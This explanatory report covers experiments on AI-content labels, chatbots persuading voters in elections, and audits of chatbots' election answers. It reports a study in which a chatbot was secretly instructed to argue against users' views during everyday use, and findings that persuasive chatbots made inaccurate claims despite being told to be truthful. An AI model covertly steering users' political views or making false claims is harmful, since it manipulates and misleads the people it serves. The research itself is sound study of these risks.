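Experiment 1, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and 14 posts. A control group saw a post without a label, while four groups saw one labeled "AI-Generated," "Artificial," "Manipulated" or "False." On average, a label reduced belief by 0.21 standard deviations (SD). The "AI-Generated" label reduced it by 0.14 SD, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False." The gap between "AI-Generated" and "Manipulated" was statistically significant, but the gap between "AI-Generated" and "False" was not.

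These labels differed in several ways, so Experiment 2 varied each element separately. In December 2023, the team showed 29 posts to 4,356 new participants. The label could describe the image as AI-generated, describe it as edited or digitally altered, or omit how it was made. Each version came with or without a warning that the image could mislead people. This 3 × 2 design produced six groups, one of which saw no label.

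Labels reduced belief by an average of 0.25 standard deviations in this experiment. The label combining "misleading" and "AI-generated" had the largest effect, 0.34 standard deviations. Assuming answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, that would be about 0.4 points on the five-point scale.

Based on the averages in the paper, labeling an image "AI-generated" reduced belief by about 0.23 SD, and labeling it "misleading" reduced belief by about 0.21. A label combining the two reduced belief by 0.34 SD, less than the 0.44 sum of their separate effects. This shortfall could be due to chance, but a similar one in ratings of the image's credibility was statistically significant. People may take either phrase as a general reason for caution, so adding the second has less effect.

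The effects on sharing were weaker. In Experiment 1, the three labels that did not mention AI all made people less willing to share, but the estimated reduction from the "AI-Generated" label was only 0.04 SD. In Experiment 2, it was 0.07 SD. Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, though the 95% confidence intervals include reductions of up to 0.15 and 0.18 SD. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025) also reports that more detailed AI labels were clearer to users and did not reduce their engagement.

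People can enjoy or share a picture they don't believe, which may explain why the labels affected sharing less than belief. This may be fine for a platform that only wants to tell users how an image was made, since harmless art stays in circulation, but a platform that wants to stop fakes from spreading needs a stronger measure, such as showing them to fewer people.

As expected, participants rated the "AI-Generated" label as more informative about how the image was made than "False" or "Misleading." But on average they said that every label helped them at least somewhat to judge whether the content was true, including labels that were not about truth. Taking such a label as a sign that an image was misleading was correct in these experiments, because every image was misleading, but it would often be wrong on a platform full of harmless AI images.

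The results have other limits. Willingness to share was self-reported. Each person saw only one post, so the experiments can't show whether people stop noticing labels after seeing many of them. All the participants were Americans, and they took part in 2023, when many people knew little about generative AI. For ethical reasons, the team avoided images about active conflicts or serious personal misconduct, although fakes of that kind may do the most harm.

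In both experiments the team excluded people who failed two simple attention checks. In Experiment 1, these were almost a fifth of those who consented. Berinsky had earlier advised against deleting inattentive respondents. The team excluded them before anyone saw a label, so the exclusions could not bias the comparison between groups, but they probably make the effects larger than they would be among people scrolling through a feed. Even among those who remained, some said they had not noticed the label at first.

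MIT grants paid for the study. Rand and Berinsky declared that they had previously received research funding from Google, and Rand had also received funding from Meta. Wittenberg went to work for Meta after the research was done. Both companies label AI content, so they have an interest in the subject. But the team registered its hypotheses and analysis plans in advance and published its data, which makes it easier for others to check the results.

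### True claims and unlabeled fakes

Later researchers added the content that the *PNAS Nexus* experiments had left out. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two survey experiments on political news posts, with 11,044 participants. As intended, labels made people less likely to think AI images were authentic. They also made people less willing to believe and share the posts, even when the claims were true. A newspaper could therefore lose credibility by labeling an AI-generated picture that illustrates an accurate story.

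In *Security Benefits and Side Effects of Labeling AI-Generated Images*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) tested posts that paired true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images, in all four combinations. In April 2025 they showed 24 posts to each of 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts. Labels on AI-generated images reduced belief in both true and false claims. Participants also found false claims with human-made images more credible when other posts carried labels.

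This last result concerns the top right cell of the policy brief's table, a real picture with a false caption. These posts correctly had no label, since no AI was involved, but people seem to have taken the missing label as a sign that the claim was sound. The test may exaggerate the problem, because the researchers told people to look for false claims, which most people scrolling through a feed don't do, and told two of the groups that the platform flagged AI images.

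The implied authenticity effect predicted in the brief also appears to be real but small. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users six AI images and six real photographs, mostly on political subjects. In two of the three groups, half of the AI images carried labels. Labels reduced the perceived authenticity of AI images by about 0.27 SD. The "AI-generated" label worked as well as the "Misleading" label, but the comparison is less informative because the text under the "Misleading" label also mentioned AI. Seeing labels raised the perceived authenticity of unlabeled images by 0.057 SD, about a fifth of the size of the reduction for AI images.

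When the researchers analyzed unlabeled real photographs and unlabeled AI images separately, the increase in trust was statistically significant only for the real photographs, although the study was too small to establish a difference between the two. Greater trust in real photographs would be a benefit of labeling rather than a drawback.

The German figures allow a rough estimate of when partial labeling backfires. On a scale from 0 to 1, a label lowered the perceived authenticity of a fake by about 0.09, and seeing labels elsewhere raised it by about 0.02 for unlabeled images. If a platform labels a share *p* of fakes, their average perceived authenticity changes by:

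−0.09*p* + 0.02(1 − *p*)

This is negative when *p* is above about 0.18, so for fakes, labels would do more good than harm if the platform caught at least one in five. The estimate assumes that the side effect stays the same size however many fakes are labeled, and it ignores any loss of belief in true posts.

One possible remedy is to label real photographs too. YouTube already shows a "Captured with a camera" notice on some videos whose origin it can confirm, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues. Viewers who expect such a notice on authentic material have less reason to trust an unlabeled image.

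### Labels on persuasive arguments

Much AI-generated political content is text, often arguing for a policy rather than reporting an event. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested labels on such messages with 1,601 Americans. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o write arguments for four proposals, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Participants rated their support for one proposal from 0 to 100, read the argument, and rated their support again. A third were told that an expert AI model had written the argument, a third were told that a human policy expert had, and a third saw no label.

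The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points. The AI label made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone in the group that saw it believed it. Compared with no label, its estimated effect was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The label might therefore have removed up to about 18% of the persuasive effect, but probably not more. It also didn't significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. Gallegos and colleagues published the final version in *PNAS Nexus* in 2026.

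This result is compatible with the image experiments because a photograph and an argument support a claim in different ways. A picture of Trump being arrested is evidence of an arrest only if a camera took it, so it gives people no reason to think the arrest happened once they learn that a computer made it. The argument that colleges should pay their athletes because they earn large sums from them is equally strong whoever wrote it, and readers can judge it for themselves.

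Readers depend on the author for facts they can't check, so the label could still affect whether they believe those facts. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults an article about giving everyone a basic income. Some versions ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated the report. The statement lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale but had no detectable effect on support for the policy.

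Unlike the Republican and Democratic sources in Berinsky's death panels experiments, an AI label doesn't show which political side the author is on. A label naming the campaign that commissioned the message might have a larger effect, but Gallegos and colleagues did not test one.

Their result may also depend on the material. They chose subjects on which few people had firm views, asked for arguments based on evidence, and described the AI as an expert. Personal stories might lose more of their persuasiveness if readers learned that no one had lived through them.

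### Labeling laws in late 2026

Governments began to require labels while researchers were still gathering this evidence. In the EU, the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act have applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that other software can detect. Those who use it must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Special arrangements apply to art and satire, and to text that a human has reviewed and taken editorial responsibility for.

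The code is voluntary and offers companies a standard EU icon. The Commission has judged the code adequate for showing compliance with the law, according to Reed Smith's *Transparency obligations for AI-generated content*.

The EU rule on deepfakes combines the policy brief's two goals. It applies to content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so it leaves out most harmless art. But it only requires disclosure that the content is artificial. In Experiment 2, adding a warning that the image could mislead increased the reduction in belief from about 0.23 to 0.34 SD. If that warning were required, someone would have to judge whether each image could mislead, which is more open to dispute than whether it is artificial.

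California's AI Transparency Act took effect in August 2026, as Hernandez (2026) reported in *Landmark AI transparency law takes effect in California*. It originally covered AI systems with more than a million monthly users. On September 30 the state enacted SB 1000, which immediately removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026). The act now covers anyone who produces a generative AI system publicly accessible in California. Congress passed neither of two federal labeling bills introduced in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness*.

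The main objection to these mandates is that they burden honest people most. Someone who uses AI to illustrate a true story must add a label that makes readers doubt it, while someone who wants to deceive can leave the label off and may benefit from its absence. Tech Policy Press' *Lawmakers Push for AI Labels* raises a related concern, that current labels describe technical changes without telling audiences whether those changes matter. And if labels don't make arguments less persuasive, requiring them on political text offers little protection against manipulation.

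Supporters of labels can argue that people are entitled to know when text or images were made by AI, whatever effect this has on their opinions. That is a good argument for disclosure, but it does not show that disclosure will reduce misinformation. The evidence is stronger for visible labels on realistic fakes than for labels on everything made with AI.

By October 11, the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 videos from the 2026 US midterm campaign that were made at least partly with AI, and more than 70% did not disclose it, Fortune reported that month in "Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads." Not all of these videos were deceptive, since some campaigns used AI only in place of stock footage. Based on the German figures, if only 30% of fakes were labeled, the average fake would lose about 0.013 in perceived authenticity on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.09 if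 all were labeled.

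## AI chatbots, persuasion and elections

Before studying chatbots, Berinsky and his colleagues tested two other technologies that people feared would transform political persuasion. The first was online video. For a 2021 article, "The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text," they showed 7,609 Americans messages drawn from 72 clips, either as a video or as a written transcript, and compared them with people who saw neither. People were more likely to believe an event had happened if they watched the video than if they read the transcript, but video changed their attitudes only slightly more than text did.

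The second was microtargeting, or showing each kind of voter the message most likely to persuade them. In a 2023 article, "Quantifying the Potential Persuasive Returns to Political Microtargeting," Berinsky and colleagues used machine learning to match advertisements to people. When all the ads were about the same policy, matching beat other ways of choosing them by 70% or more on average. But the advantage appeared mainly on one of the two policies tested, and matching on more than one personal trait did not increase it.

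A chatbot might do better than either because it can respond to what each person says.

### The *Nature* experiments

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, December 2025) reports four experiments on chatbots that argue for a side in an election. Berinsky was one of its eight authors. Before the 2024 US presidential election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference from 0 (Kamala Harris) to 100 (Donald Trump). Each then talked briefly with a chatbot that argued for a randomly chosen candidate, and rated their preference again. The researchers told the chatbot to be positive, respectful and factual. Participants knew that it would try to persuade them.

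The team ran similar experiments in 2025 on the Canadian contest between Mark Carney and Pierre Poilievre and the Polish one between Rafał Trzaskowski and Karol Nawrocki. In both countries, the team instructed some of the chatbots not to use facts or evidence.

| Election | Participants | Effect on preference, in points (95% confidence interval) | Effect without facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 (2.0 to 3.7) | Not tested |
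| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 (7.5 to 12.6) | 4.2 |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 (6.7 to 13.2) | 2.2 |

Each effect is the gap between people whose chatbot argued for one candidate and people whose chatbot argued for the other, so it is larger than the effect of one conversation compared with none. If the two chatbots were equally persuasive, each moved people by about 1.4 points in the United States and 5 points in Canada and Poland.

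The effect was probably smaller in the United States because opinions there were more fixed. A statistical model based mainly on people's earlier ratings explained 94% of the variation in their later ones, compared with about 79% in Canada and Poland. Trump and Harris were very well known, while Carney had led his party for less than two months when Canadians voted. The model's figures imply an effect of about 0.07 standard deviations in the United States and a little over 0.25 in the other two countries.

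In the fourth experiment, 501 participants rated their support, from 0 to 100, for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize some psychedelic drugs, an issue on which people had heard fewer arguments. Among the 99 who were strongly opposed, a chatbot arguing for the measure raised support by 14.8 points relative to a control group, though with so few people the true figure could be anywhere from 6 to 24. Among people without extreme views, those whose chatbot argued for the measure ended up 22.7 points more supportive than those whose chatbot argued against it.

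Much of the chatbots' persuasive effect seems to have come from facts. Forbidding them to use facts reduced the effect by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. But a chatbot that can't mention facts can also say little about policy, so the drop may reflect the loss of a substantial argument more than the loss of evidence itself. In Poland, a chatbot that didn't tailor its arguments to the individual was only 1.6 points less effective than the standard one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This fits the 2023 finding that more detailed targeting adds little.

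About 34% of the immediate US effect remained after 41 days, according to a referee's report in *Nature*'s peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*. That leaves a gap of about 1 point (0.34 × 2.88) between the two groups, which would be about half a point per conversation.

### Accuracy and misinformation

Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). They did so despite instructions to be truthful. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who reviewed the paper and wrote a commentary on it, warned that AI persuasion "can exploit imbalances in what the models 'know'." A model trained on more false claims from one side would tend to repeat more of them when arguing for that side.

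The gap could also come from bias in the AI system that the team used to rate the claims. The team compared the system's ratings with those of a politically balanced group of people, which makes this explanation less likely.

Berinsky told the Boston Globe, in a remark quoted by MIT News, that he didn't think AI would necessarily make misinformation more persuasive, "but it's easier to create misinformation." The *Nature* results mostly fit this view. Chatbots that made more accurate claims were no more or less persuasive, so making false claims gave them no advantage. David Rand, Berinsky's co-author on the paper, made the same point in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*: "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth."

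Still, the experiments give some reason to qualify Berinsky's remark. If accuracy makes no difference, a false claim in a conversation full of facts may persuade as well as a true one, and a chatbot, unlike a false headline, can defend the claim when the user objects. The experiments varied whether chatbots could use facts, but not whether those facts were true. One referee suggested testing the idea directly by adding or removing false claims at random.

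### The referees' objections

The referees generally liked the first version of the paper, which covered only the US election and the Massachusetts measure. But one pointed out that people who agree to talk to a chatbot in a survey may be unusually open to persuasion, and that distraction or cynicism could weaken the effect in a real campaign. The same referee wanted evidence from more models and countries, and on actual behavior such as voting or donating.

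Two referees, Nai and Vargiu, questioned the paper's explanation of why the chatbots persuaded people. The first version linked the chatbots' success to polite, factual and personalized arguments, but the researchers had told the chatbots to argue that way. The referees asked whether the result showed only that the models followed instructions.

The Canadian and Polish experiments answered several of these objections. The effect also appeared outside the United States, and because the researchers assigned the no-facts instruction at random, the finding about facts no longer relied on a correlation. In Canada the team also compared the effects of models from three families: 11.0 points for GPT, 10.6 for DeepSeek and 8.6 for Llama. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the groups were small enough that Llama could have been anywhere from 8 points less effective than GPT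 to 4 points more effective.

Another dispute was about chance findings, since some results will look significant by luck when a study has dozens of outcomes and subgroups. The authors first cited a blog post to argue that a study testing one main hypothesis needs no correction for this. The referee objected that the paper interpreted far more than one result. The published supplement corrects for the false discovery rate, and the main effects in all three elections remain significant by a wide margin.

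The experiments measured only what people said, and all of them had agreed to take part. In Canada, the share who said they would vote for Poilievre was 9.8 percentage points higher after a pro-Poilievre conversation than after a pro-Carney one. A stated voting intention is closer to behavior than a rating is, but participants knew what the chatbot was trying to do, and some may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. This would less easily explain the part of the US effect that lasted for a month.

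### The delivery problem

Berinsky discussed the findings with Thomas Edsall of the *New York Times* in April 2026. *Political campaigns have no idea what's about to hit them* (Daniel, 2026) quotes him as saying that worry about AI in politics is often "anxiety about persuasion itself, displaced onto a new technology." He also said that in a controlled conversation, AI had shifted attitudes more than traditional ads. But he said the idea that it could decide an election "still has to clear the delivery problem — and nobody has" (MIT Political Science, *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*).

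Lin and colleagues compared chatbots with ads only indirectly, taking the figures for ads from earlier experiments. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes the paper for this. It reports experiments that tested chatbots against real campaign ads, and it also concludes that AI can be a powerful alternative to ads.

To persuade voters with a chatbot, a campaign must first get them to talk to it, whereas an ad can reach them during a football game. If 5% of voters had a conversation that still moved them by half a point a month later, the average preference in the whole electorate would move by 0.025 points.

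A company that controls a popular chatbot might avoid this problem by slipping political arguments into ordinary conversations. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, using a chatbot they had built. Registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, 3,160 in all, used it for a month to get accustomed to it and then for another eight weeks. During those eight weeks, one randomly chosen group had a version with secret instructions to argue against their views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fit naturally. The others had an ordinary version. At the end, some of these people also had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

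Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about zero to 0.069), compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. On a yes-or-no question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the effects were about 1 percentage point for hidden persuasion and about 21 for the open conversation.

The hidden arguments often did not come up. After five weeks, only a third of the group had seen basic income mentioned, so the researchers added an economic news story and suggested topics to the app. Even then, the total reached only 60%. The researchers had chosen basic income partly because it is easy to bring up when people talk about work or money, and partly because people seemed open to changing their minds about it. Velez and colleagues note that even randomly chosen messages had affected opinion on it in the 2023 microtargeting study.

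The effect was weak only partly because 40% of participants never saw a mention. If the effect came entirely from the 60% who did, it averaged about 0.057 SD (0.034/0.60) among them, less than a sixth of the open conversation's effect. A brief remark that must not arouse suspicion seems to persuade much less than a full argument. Timing may also have contributed, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately but the effect of some hidden remarks weeks later.

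This is strong evidence for Berinsky's caution, although it concerns a policy that was not on the ballot. Participants were also paid to have at least ten conversations a week, which gave the hidden arguments more chances to come up than they would have with people who rarely use a chatbot. Open persuasion works much better, but users can see it and end the conversation. Knowing that the speaker is an AI wouldn't necessarily make them leave, since participants in the *Nature* experiments knew they were talking to one, and labels did not weaken AI-written arguments in the study by Gallegos and colleagues.

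Some voters ask chatbots about the election on their own initiative. In a February 2026 poll cited by Carnegie Endowment (2026), 39% of US voters said they were very or somewhat likely to use one to learn about candidates or elections. Estimates of how many adults have done so range from 8% to 40%, depending on how pollsters ask. The answers these people get matter even if nobody has instructed the chatbots to persuade.

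### Tracking what chatbots say about elections

In 2026 Berinsky began leading a project to record those answers, the LLM Election Observatory, with Chara Podimata, who studies computing and operations research at MIT, and the political scientist Charles Stewart III. (LLM stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.) The team asks several AI systems the same set of questions every few days (Abazorius, 2026, *Q&A*). The questions cover topics such as how officials certify results, divisive issues, news coverage and who will win. The team also varies the imagined user's location, party and identity. Anyone can use a public dashboard to choose a question, a user description and a date, and read how a model responded.

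Because the wording of the questions is fixed, it can't explain a change in a model's answers after a debate. Likewise, if a model answers a Republican in Texas differently from a Democrat in Texas, the stated party is the likely cause, provided the gap is larger than the ordinary variation between repeated answers.

The Observatory has published chatbots' answers but drawn few conclusions from them. In September 2026 the team said it was too early to make definitive judgments about bias or accuracy and it was still developing its statistical methods, according to Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*. Berinsky did say that voters should not treat AI as a neutral source. Two days before the November midterms, MIT News' *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms* quoted him telling CNN that people like AI because it gives them "a single answer,"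 even if they don't say they trust it. He worried that someone who knows only a little about politics would take that answer as definitive, whereas a page of search results at least shows that sources differ.

Podimata had used a similar method in 2024 with Sarah Cen, Aleksander Mądry and others. They asked a dozen models 12,000 election questions almost every day until the November vote and collected more than 16 million responses, according to a Tech Brew report summarized by MIT News. According to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*, some models changed their answers a lot when the prompt described the user differently, while others were more stable. The researchers also studied which traits the models associated with each candidate and what their answers implied about who would win.

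The 2024 study collected enough responses to detect gradual changes and compare models in detail. But telling a model "I am a Republican" is an artificial way to test how it treats Republicans, because most people don't state their party before asking a question. A chatbot may instead infer it from months of earlier conversations.

A team from Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project examined that possibility in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026). Between October 31 and November 3, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that asked political questions through their own accounts. It asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of the user on and twice with it off. Two AI models from different companies then scored each answer's slant on a seven-point scale from −3 (most favorable to Democrats) to +3 (most favorable to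 Republicans). Neither model was told which answers had used memory.

The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice. The team calculated the effect of memory as:

average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between answers with the same setting

In an invented example, the two answers with memory score 1 and 0.5, and the two without it score 0.5 and 0. Comparing each answer with memory to each answer without it gives gaps of 0.5, 1, 0 and 0.5, which average 0.5. The two answers within each setting also differ by 0.5, so the effect of memory is zero. Comparing only the averages, 0.75 and 0.25, would have made memory look important.

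In the real data the effect was 0.12 SD, or roughly 0.1 points on the scale. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 SD toward the user's own party. ChatGPT openly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, so the slant came mainly from what the answers emphasized. Some answers shifted more than the average. For a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy, the answer was rated 0 without memory and −3 with memory, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate. The team calls these results preliminary.

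Algorithms+Elections Project cites the Observatory as an example of research that doesn't reflect how people really use chatbots. Such audits usually query a model through a programming interface, which lacks the memory, the hidden instructions and some of the search tools of the public product. This seriously limits what they can show about the answers voters read. It matters less for detecting whether a model's answers change over time or in response to a stated party, because those comparisons require everything else to stay the same.

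The Princeton audit also has limits. It covered one chatbot over four days, and its 160 participants were willing to give researchers access to their accounts. Political scientists wrote the questions, so the audit doesn't measure what people would have asked on their own. Unlike the Observatory's repeated runs, it also can't track how answers changed during the campaign.

None of these projects measured whether the answers changed anyone's mind. The Princeton figure of 0.10 SD measures the slant of the answers, so it can't be compared with the effects on opinion in the *Nature* experiments. Lin and colleagues found the largest effects when a chatbot argued against a person's preferred candidate, whereas ChatGPT's memory moved answers toward the side the user already supported. If that slant affects voters at all, it may make them more certain of their choice.
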